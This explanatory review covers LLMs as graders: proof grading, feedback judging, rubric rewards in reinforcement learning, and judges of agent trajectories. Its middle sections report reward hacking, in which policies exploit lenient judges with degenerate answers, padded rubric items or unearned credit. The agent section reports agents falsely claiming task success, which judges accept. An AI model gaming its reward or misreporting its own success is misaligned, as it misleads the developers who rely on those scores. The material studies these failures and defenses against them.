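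The most recent study covers newer models. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should cost a certain number of points. This produced 48 flawed or intact solutions, which two experts then graded. The main measure, quadratic weighted kappa, extends Cohen's kappa to ordered grades:

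$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is how often one grader gave $i$ points and the other gave $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often that pair would occur by chance. A three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. The two experts' agreement was 0.76 on this measure. They gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions, and their marks were within one point of each other on 85%.

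| Judge | Kappa with marking scheme | Average error in points | Kappa without | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning on | 0.63 | −0.6 | 0.40 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | +1.0 | 0.44 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | +1.4 | 0.37 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | +1.9 | 0.45 | −0.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | +1.9 | 0.37 | −1.0 |

A positive error means the judge was too generous. The judges that had the marking scheme also had a reference solution. This material helped the first three models but made Qwen and Kimi less accurate and far more generous. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that weaker judges compare a proof's wording with the scheme line by line and award most of the points. The test may encourage this because each flawed proof started as the reference solution and still resembles it, whereas ordinary wrong proofs often take a different approach. The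 study also had a small sample of 48 solutions to six problems and didn't include the strongest models of 2026.

The researchers' own method starts by having the model write the best case for each mark from 0 to 7. The model then rates how fair one of those marks is, chooses another to rate, and so on. At round $t$, it examines the mark $g$ with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_g + c\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{N_g}}$$

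where $\hat\mu_g$ is that mark's average fairness rating so far and $N_g$ is the number of times the model has rated it. The second term gives rarely examined marks a chance. Compared with a majority vote over 16 ordinary gradings, the method raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 and reduced its generosity from 1.4 points to 0.3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash barely improved, from 0.64 to 0.66.

Judges can also be too harsh. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, by Sapkota and Murshed (2026), six models graded 28 undergraduate exams in discrete mathematics. With a prompt that required complete justification, the models were often too harsh. A more lenient prompt brought every model closer to the human marks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in the total score fell from 12.7 points to 8.0, but the correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34, so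 its marks ordered the students less accurately. Sapkota and Murshed wrote the lenient prompt after seeing the harsh results, so it might not suit another instructor's exam. How much credit an unfinished argument deserves is partly a matter of grading policy, which a judge can't infer from the mathematics.

### Grading step by step

A judge can assess each step of a solution instead of giving one mark for the whole. This shows where an argument fails, which makes the mark easier for a person to check. Mahdavi and colleagues do something similar in five stages. The model groups known solutions by approach, finds the group closest to the proof being graded, breaks that solution into its main ideas, divides the 7 points among them, and marks the proof against this scheme. They report better agreement with human marks than single-step grading achieves. Matching the approach matters because a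 model that can solve a problem one way may still be unable to assess how far a different approach has progressed.

Frequent checks create more chances for false alarms. A judge that wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps will object to at least one step in a correct 20-step proof

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

of the time, if its errors are independent. Adding up the marks for separate steps has a different problem. A false claim early on can undermine everything after it, even if each later step follows correctly from the one before.

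Developers also train reward models for this purpose. An outcome reward model scores a complete solution, while a process reward model scores each step. Luong and colleagues cite work by Lightman and colleagues in which supervising each step improved results on a mathematics benchmark. Ospanov and colleagues used two small reward models of each kind to choose the best of 16 written gradings. Averaged over four judges, the two kinds did about equally well, and both did slightly worse than a majority vote. This is only weak evidence about step-by-step grading of proofs, because the reward models assessed gradings rather than the proofs themselves.

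A formal language such as Lean removes the need for a judge, because a program checks every step. But someone has to write the proof in that language first, and the program accepts or rejects it without awarding partial credit.

### Judges that approve almost everything

Open-ended feedback on code often has no single correct answer and no test that can check it. In *Beyond Consensus*, a 2025 study from the National University of Singapore, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues had 14 models write feedback on 366 buggy Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models. The labels for GPT-4's feedback came from an earlier dataset, and labeling the other five models' feedback took about 200 hours.

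Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. The table shows how a judge that accepts 96% of correct items and catches 25% of wrong ones would perform as the share of wrong items grows.

| Share of items that are wrong | 7.5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
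| The judge's accuracy | 90.7% | 81.8% | 60.5% |
| Accuracy of approving everything | 92.5% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Share of items the judge approves | 94.4% | 91.8% | 85.5% |

In the first column, the judge is over 90% accurate but still does worse than if it had approved everything. The bottom row is more troubling for a developer comparing models, because a much worse model looks only slightly worse: when the true share of correct items falls from 92.5% to 50%, the judge's estimate falls only from 94% to 86%.

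The more useful judge can also score lower on accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other model, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. With 7.5% of the feedback invalid, its accuracy is about 82%, well below that of a judge that approves nearly everything.

This leniency may depend on the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 85.4% of Dekoninck and colleagues' proofs correctly. Since 64% of the proofs were wrong, it must have caught at least 77% of the wrong ones. The judges of these proofs had a detailed definition of an acceptable proof, while feedback can be wrong in its diagnosis, its suggested fix or both. All 14 judges in the Singapore study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may catch more errors.

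Combining the judges by majority vote didn't help much, since they were all too lenient. The majority caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues did better by rejecting an item whenever at least 4 of the 14 judges objected. This rule estimated each model's share of valid feedback to within 2.8 percentage points, but it still caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback. The estimates were close because the mistakes nearly canceled out. Among 1,000 typical items, the rule would wrongly reject about 42 valid ones and wrongly accept about 52 invalid ones. It is therefore reasonable to use the rule for comparing models, but it does poorly at keeping bad feedback from students.

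A developer who knows a judge's error rates can also correct its estimate directly. If $P$ is the share of items the judge approves, $v^+$ the share of correct items it accepts and $v^-$ the share of wrong items it catches, then the true share of correct items is

$$g = \frac{P + v^- - 1}{v^+ + v^- - 1}$$

With $v^+ = 0.96$ and $v^- = 0.25$, the denominator is only 0.21, so a one-point error in $P$ becomes an error of almost five points in $g$. Jain and colleagues reduced this problem by fitting the error rates of all 14 judges together, using human labels for five models' feedback. Their largest error was 1.2 points. The method assumes that a judge catches the same share of every model's mistakes, which may not hold for a new model whose mistakes are harder to spot.

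## Rubric scores as training rewards, and how models exploit them

A judge can check a math answer against a reference or a proof against a marking scheme, but most requests come with neither. For these, developers can supply a rubric, a list of separate criteria for a good answer, and have a judge check the answer against each one. The idea comes from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey (Chen, Han et al., 2026), describes how researchers first used rubrics to evaluate language models and later to train them.

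### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), at the company Scale AI, set out the standard method in *Rubrics as Rewards*. A language model reads a prompt and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria for that prompt alone. It labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. During training, a judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, recorded as $c_j = 1$ or $0$. The reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

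$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

One question in their medical dataset is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction, but the reference answer is about 150 because correcting too fast is dangerous. Suppose one answer works through the formula and recommends the full 780, while another recommends 150 and gives a one-line reason.

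| Criterion, abridged | Weight | Full dose, with working | Safe dose, brief reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | First half only | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | Yes | No |
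| Warns about overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |

With a strict judge, the dangerous answer earns 2.0 of 5.3 points, or 0.38, and the safe one earns 2.6 points, or 0.49. If the judge gives credit for the half-met criterion, the dangerous answer scores 0.51, which is higher than the safe one.

The alternative is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score from 1 to 10. Nobody has to set numerical weights, and the judge can decide that a dangerous dose outweighs everything else. But the score no longer shows which criteria the answer failed, and the judge's impression of one quality can affect its view of the others. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) call this second problem criterion conflation in *Autorubric*, and their software avoids it by making a separate call to the judge for each criterion.

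Some parts of a judgment remain hard even after it is split up. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models check reports from AI research tools against 931 criteria written by experts. The models agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. On criteria that called for critical analysis, they disagreed about 28% of the time, twice as often as on criteria about listing things or going into depth.

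### Results in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 prompts in each field, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their main baseline, the same judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Having the judge use the rubric to give one overall score produced relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The overall score also did better than the weighted sum.

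In a second experiment, they trained on some of HealthBench's own prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

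Either a rubric or a reference answer adds about 8 points, and having both adds 12. The gain from a rubric written without a reference may come partly from o3-mini, which wrote it and reasons better than the judge. The weights seem to matter little. In a related test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfall criteria left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are bad at predicting which mistakes a rubric should list.

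GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the final answers on HealthBench, which seriously weakens those results. A policy that had only learned what GPT-4o-mini scores highly would also have done well. The GPQA-Diamond result is more reliable because that test has an answer key, but it shows a much smaller improvement.

Developers have since adapted the method to other kinds of work. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents to write research reports. The judge scores each rubric criterion from 0 to 4, and these scores determine half the reward. The other half depends on formatting, citations and use of search. *AMARIS* (2026) revises rubrics during training. A model reviews the policy's answers for signs of reward hacking and decides whether to patch the rubric or raise its standard.

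At least one leading developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, has documented its use of rubrics. According to Kimi's page on K2, an open model Moonshot released in 2025, a judge uses rubrics to select good training examples from simulated agent tasks. During reinforcement learning, K2 also judges its own answers to requests that no program can check, such as writing a research report. This avoids the need for a separate judge, but K2 may overlook the same mistakes when judging as when writing.

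### How group-based training uses the scores

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, often 8 or 16, and the judge scores them all. The algorithm then compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's mean $\bar r$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $s$:

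$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

The result is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect grows with the size of the advantage.

Suppose the judge simply accepts or rejects each of eight answers. If it accepts a share $q$ of them, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$, and each accepted answer has an advantage of

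$$\hat A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

| Accepted answers out of eight | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |

A correct answer to a prompt that the policy usually fails is valuable, so it makes sense to reinforce it strongly. But if all eight answers are wrong and the judge mistakenly accepts one, that answer also gets an advantage of 2.47. When the judge accepts half the group, a wrongly accepted answer gets only 0.94.

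Rubric scores raise a related problem because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If seven answers score 0.50 and one scores 0.52, the last one's advantage is again 2.47, the same as if the seven had scored 0 and the last had scored 1. The extra 0.02 might come from a better answer or from a stock phrase that satisfied a minor criterion.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

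Judges sometimes accept degenerate answers, which contain no real attempt at the problem. Testing a judge on a list of such answers shows which ones it accepts, but a policy can't learn to exploit a flaw unless it sometimes produces the answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore combined the two rates into a measure they call exposure. If the policy writes $N$ answers per training step, produces a certain kind of degenerate answer at rate $\hat p$, and the judge accepts that kind at rate $f$, then

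$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times f$$

Exposure is the expected number of rewards per step for a given kind of answer at the start of training. In one run with 256 answers per step, the policy produced one kind 2.13% of the time and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, so its exposure was 3.3. The judge accepted another kind 90% of the time, but the policy produced it only 0.59% of the time, so its exposure was 1.4. The policy exploited the first kind, although someone testing only the judge would have predicted the second.

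Lyu and colleagues trained a policy on math problems against seven judges, which compared its answers with the correct ones. They tracked 14 kinds of degenerate answer and predicted before training which kind the policy would exploit first. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it started with the kind that had the highest exposure, a measure that combines how often the judge accepts that kind of answer and how often the policy produces it. The acceptance rate alone would have identified the correct kind in 6 of these runs, and the production rate alone in only 2.

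All 12 cases involved hard problems, which the policy had originally solved in only one or two of eight attempts. The judges accepted degenerate answers equally often on hard and easy problems, but each accepted answer received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard ones. The hard and easy problems came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. The policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. Newer judges can also be vulnerable to a single kind of degenerate answer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected nearly every kind but accepted one kind 85% of the time, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted no kind more than 1.5% of the time.

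The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers taught it to produce degenerate answers before reinforcement learning. In the main runs, these answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Without this seeding, only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers fit any of the 14 degenerate kinds, and three unseeded runs showed no exploitation. The experiment therefore shows which flaw a policy ends up exploiting when several are available, but gives little evidence about how often policies find flaws unaided. The prediction still held in six further runs where the seeded answers were only 3% to 3.8% of the examples.

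Exposure also predicts only the first flaw that a policy exploits. Once degenerate answers of one kind make up most of a group, their advantage shrinks, and another kind that the judge accepts even more often can replace them. This happened in several runs, so a developer who checks for exploitation only at the end of training might miss the flaw that the policy exploited first.

### Higher scores and worse answers

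Degenerate answers are easy for a person to notice, but policies trained on rubrics more often write answers that only look thorough, as the over-trained Constitutional AI models did with their stock reassurances. This can happen when the judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or when the rubric omits things that matter.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by grading answers with three strong models that supplied no training rewards: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three outside models rejected.

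With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Late in training, the policy was therefore mostly learning how to get credit it didn't deserve. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upward.

The judge gave undeserved credit in three ways, each about equally often. It credited answers that met only part of a criterion, as in the bicarbonate example, inferred claims that the answer never made, and accepted statements on the right topic that missed the specific point. GPT-OSS-120B made these mistakes about one-seventh as often as GPT-4o-mini, but in nearly the same proportions.

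Better judging didn't solve the second problem. For the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the three outside models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a 7-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

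The likely reason is that about 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewards an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% rewards avoiding mistakes or unwanted material. Rubric writers can easily list what an answer should contain, but they can't list every way it could be wrong or bloated.

Adding a criterion against excessive length may not help if the judge can't apply it. In a test by Rao and Callison-Burch on 100 synthetic conversations, Gemini 3 Flash recognized only 14% of the answers labeled too long.

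*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the criteria. With a weighted sum, a policy can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. The researchers tested this before any training by editing answers to 300 medical prompts. Naming a concrete item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

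Training then pushed the policy toward the easy points. Qwen3-4B's score on the kind of criteria it trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on a separate set written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. In an answer about one emergency, the advice to call 911 appeared only after more than 2,000 characters. Cutting the answers by 42% barely changed the score on the physicians' criteria, so length was not the whole problem.

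Models applied the criteria in both studies, so neither shows directly that patients or physicians would prefer the original answers. But the drop in the second study appeared on criteria that physicians wrote, so the drop is hard to dismiss as one judge's dislike of long answers.

### Drift penalties and gradient regularization

The traditional defense is a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model, but this penalty also limits useful learning. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a stronger penalty restored the lost quality only when the policy had stopped improving on the training reward. Many recent training runs, including those by Lyu and colleagues, omit the penalty.

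Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a different penalty. They argue that exploits tend to sit on sharp peaks, where a small change to the policy causes a large change in reward. A steep slope has a large gradient, so they subtract the gradient's squared length from the average reward $J(\phi)$, where $\phi$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty:

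$$\max_\phi \; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\phi J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

Unlike the KL penalty, this lets the policy move far from the starting model as long as it avoids steep regions. The researchers tested both penalties on grade-school math, using either a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the correct answer or a program that checked the policy's answer. The table gives the policies' real accuracy.

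| Penalty | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, judge | 0.5B policy, program | 1.5B policy, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

When trained against the judge without a penalty, the larger policy lost almost all of its ability to solve the problems, even though the judge had the correct answers. Gradient regularization worked better than the KL penalty in every column, but policies trained against the judge with gradient regularization still did worse than policies trained against the program with no penalty.

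The models were small, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favor a region where the reward is flat but wrong. A mild, steady preference for longer answers might create such a region, because no single added sentence changes the reward much. The math experiments don't test for this bias.

### Stronger judges and rule-based checks

A stronger judge clearly helped Mahmoud and colleagues, but using one in training is expensive because it has to score every answer. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored training answers with GPT-4o-mini because Claude Sonnet 4.6, their stronger judge, cost at least 20 times as much per token.

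*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), whose experiments include training on medical and professional rubrics, argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. This is plausible for random errors, which slow learning but don't change its direction as long as the judge accepts good answers more often than bad ones. It is less plausible for systematic errors. For example, if the judge accepts bad answers whenever they mention the right topic, the policy can get more reward by mentioning topics.

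A program is harder to exploit than a judge, and developers can use one for some criteria even when it can't check the whole answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Huawei did this for questions about images. For a checkable criterion, such as the time on a clock, a language model extracts the value from the policy's answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy that value by mistake. A judge scores only the remaining criteria.

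With three sets of training data, this raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points over training on checkable final answers alone. The gains are modest, but the model also has limited opportunity to exploit the scores, because many of the criteria leave little to the judge's opinion.

Rules that block known exploits are less reliable. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one kind of degenerate answer, and the policy still learned to exploit the judge in all four. In the two runs where the rule blocked the kind that had originally become dominant, exploitation began only 10 and 20 training steps later. Exposure correctly predicted which kind would dominate in three of the four repeated runs, so a developer can use it to estimate which flaw to fix next.

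### Changing the rubric

Yu and colleagues also give zero reward to any answer that clearly fails an essential criterion, so that easy points can't make up for a serious failure. For the bicarbonate question, an answer recommending the full dose would get nothing. So would the brief safe answer, because the rubric lists applying the formula as essential. The rule depends on the right criteria being labeled essential, and a model usually writes those labels.

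*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead groups the criteria, typically into two to five groups per rubric. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping raised the Qwen3-4B policy's score on the separate physician-written criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, well below the original model's 54.1. The policy's score on the type of criteria used in training also rose, from 32.1 to 35.0. Having the judge give one overall score using the whole checklist recovered nearly 40% of the loss from the weighted sum, consistent with the advantage Gunjal and colleagues found for overall scores.

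In the same study, a copy of the model trained only to imitate example answers to rubric prompts, without reinforcement learning, scored 35.1 on HealthBench, compared with 34.7 for the grouped rubrics and 31.9 for the weighted sum. It also did better than the original model on the separate physician-written criteria. Although it lost about 5 points on each of two multiple-choice tests, a developer with good example answers should try imitation before training against a rubric.

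Yang and colleagues keep the rubric but randomly ignore 30% to 50% of its criteria at each training step, so that no single shortcut earns a reward every time. They score all the answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison fair. Late in training, this raised the score that a stronger judge gave an 8-billion-parameter policy by up to 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs flaws in the rubric before training begins.

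### A judge that gives no rewards

The training reward can't show whether these defenses have worked, because successful exploits and real improvements both raise it. A judge not used in training can help distinguish the two. Yang and colleagues trained a policy on rewards from GPT-4o-mini and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade it every 20 steps. On difficult HealthBench prompts, both judges' scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. A fixed difference in strictness between the judges would not explain why their scores moved in opposite directions.

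The same data also support stopping training earlier. In science, the policy trained without random dropout reached 67.5% by the stronger judge's score, then averaged 50.4% over the last third of training. The best dropout setting raised that late average only to 57.4%, about ten points below the earlier peak. A developer who noticed the peak could have kept that version of the policy and skipped the rest of training. Picking the best point from the test results slightly overstates the peak, but not by enough to close the gap.

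Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to detect the peak without an outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In their four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the outside judges' score. It can indicate when useful learning has stopped, but it can't reveal what the rubric left out.

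Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test for such detectors. They give a judge a known bias so they can identify when the policy starts to exploit it, then check whether an AI agent can find that point from the training logs.

An outside judge that uses the same incomplete rubric can catch undeserved credit, but it will still reward a policy for padding its answers with every item on the rubric. Judging without the rubric avoids this, though the verdict then depends heavily on the judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two models that were not shown the rubric compared science answers from before and after training. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers 90% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them 1% of the time.

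## Judging the trajectories of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task by clicking through websites, editing files or operating a phone, and its final message may leave out most of what it did. A judge of agents therefore assesses the trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps, whereas a rubric judge assesses one finished answer. Developers use the agent judge's verdicts to calculate benchmark scores, select successful runs as training examples, and provide rewards for reinforcement learning.

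### What the judge gets to see

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, write a web agent's trajectory as

$$\mathcal{T} = \{o_1, (r_1, a_1), o_2, (r_2, a_2), \dots, (r_{n-1}, a_{n-1}), o_n\}$$

where $o_i$ is the state of the browser at step $i$, $a_i$ is the agent's action and $r_i$ is the reason the agent gave for it. Each browser state includes a screenshot and an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the buttons, links and labels on the page.

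Most judges see only part of an agent's trajectory. One design shows the judge all of the agent's reasons and actions but only the final page. Another has a language model summarize how the page changed from step to step. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent whole trajectories in a single request, with up to hundreds of screenshots and about 500 megabytes of data. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle these requests. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about file size, the number of images or the length of the input.

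Showing the judge more screenshots doesn't always make it more accurate. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) held the cost constant and traded the number of screenshots against their resolution. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, accuracy was 91.2% with 16 screenshots at a quarter of full resolution and 86.6% with 192 screenshots at one sixty-fourth.

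Lù and colleagues removed the final page from what the judge saw. When GPT-4o mini saw the last screenshot, 64.5% of the runs it approved were real successes. When it saw only the agent's reasons and actions, 60.7% were. The judge apparently got most of its evidence from what the agent did and wrote, and little from the page.

### When the agent is wrong about its own success

This reliance is a problem when the agent has misread the screen. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second item in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge listed the filter among the agent's achievements.

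Judges also miss mistakes that the agent did not try to hide. In one case, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent only added the cereal to the cart and reported which one it had found, but the judge wrongly credited the agent with buying it.

The agent's reasoning is usually informative, so hiding it from the judge isn't an obvious fix. When Wang, Gu and colleagues added the reasoning to three screenshots, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.8%, and that of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, stayed at 83.8%. But these agents had not trained against the judge. If an agent gets a reward whenever the judge accepts its claim of success, making that claim becomes an easy way to earn the reward, much as using stock phrases is an easy way to satisfy a rubric.

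### Judges and rule-based checks make opposite mistakes

For *AgentRewardBench*, six researchers who specialize in web agents labeled 1,302 trajectories. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL, and their tasks included shopping, posting on forums and updating IT schedules. The experts recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. On a subset that a second expert also labeled, the two agreed on success 89.3% of the time.

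Lù and colleagues then tested 12 judges, mainly on precision, the share of approved runs that had succeeded. GPT-4o had the highest precision, at 69.8%. Its recall, the share of successful runs it approved, was 83.1%.

The usual alternative is a rule-based check, a small program that the benchmark's designers write for each task. These checks had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answered with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park failed, because the rule accepted only the park's name.

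The next table applies both sets of figures to 1,000 runs with an assumed success rate of 27%, about the rate the experts found on the three largest of the five task sets.

| Of 1,000 runs, 270 successful | GPT-4o judge | Rule-based checks |
|---|---|---|
| Successes approved | 224 | 151 |
| Successes rejected | 46 | 119 |
| Failures approved | 97 | 29 |
| Correct verdicts | 86% | 85% |

The rules and the judge are about equally accurate, so the choice depends on which kind of mistake is worse. A developer selecting runs to train on would do better with the rules, since about one in six of the approved runs would be a failure, compared with nearly one in three for the judge. However, the rules would also discard 44% of the successful runs.

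For a benchmark score, the judge comes closer. Both precision and recall have the number of correctly approved runs on top, so dividing one by the other leaves

$$\frac{\text{runs approved}}{\text{runs that succeeded}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

The judge overstates the success rate by about 19%, and the rules understate it by about 33%.

Neither is safe for ranking agents. The experts gave the GPT-4o agent a higher success rate than the Qwen agent on all three of the large task sets. The rules put Qwen ahead on two and tied them on the third, a reversal that Lù and colleagues hold against rule-based evaluation. But their own figures show the GPT-4o judge putting Qwen ahead on the same two sets, by about three points each time. (At least it wasn't favoring its own model.)

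The 70% precision is low partly because the agents often failed, which gave the judge more chances to approve a failure. If 53% of the runs had succeeded, a judge with the same error rates would have had a precision of about 88%.

A rule can also approve a run that it shouldn't, for example when the agent reaches the accepted answer by luck. *Hippo* (2026), which presents a method for agents to improve from past runs without retraining, used a judge to look for these lucky successes among runs that the official checks had accepted. Two people labeled 200 of these runs, half of which the judge had flagged. On the 194 where both people reached the same clear verdict, the judge agreed with them 94.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. Excluding the other six runs makes the agreement look slightly higher, and on map tasks it was only 84.6%. Still, applying a rule first and then having a judge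 check the runs it accepts looks like a sensible way to build a clean training set.

### Phone agents and newer judges

Wang, Gu and colleagues did the same for phone agents in August 2026. Nine graduate students labeled 931 trajectories from 68 Android apps, with at least two students labeling each one. They agreed 88.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The researchers then tested combinations of six judging methods and five models, and accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

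The simplest method scored highest. It shows Gemini 3 Flash up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots and the agent's actions. More elaborate methods, such as splitting the task into required states and checking each one, did not reliably do better. Among the four stronger methods, the choice of model explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of method explained 11%.

A score of 90.9% is higher than the 88.4% agreement between annotators, but by the earlier formula for two labelers, a single student would match the settled labels about 94% of the time. The improvement since 2025 is also smaller than the precision figures suggest, because GPT-4o's estimated accuracy on web tasks was already 86%.

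The two models tended to make opposite mistakes. The researchers looked at runs that at least four of five methods got wrong. There were 48 such runs with GPT-5-mini, and in 30 of them the judges had rejected a success, often because they relied too heavily on the last screenshot when the evidence appeared midway through the run. There were 78 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and in 71 the judges had approved a failure. Typically the agent had done only part of the task or ignored a condition, such as a requirement to choose the nearest parking lot. Only 22 runs were in both groups. Wang, Gu and colleagues consider these runs ambiguous, though the two models could also have misjudged them because of a shared weakness.

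### From verdicts to rankings and rewards

The same study tested what a judge's errors do downstream. For ranking agents, the best predictor of a judge's usefulness was its F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

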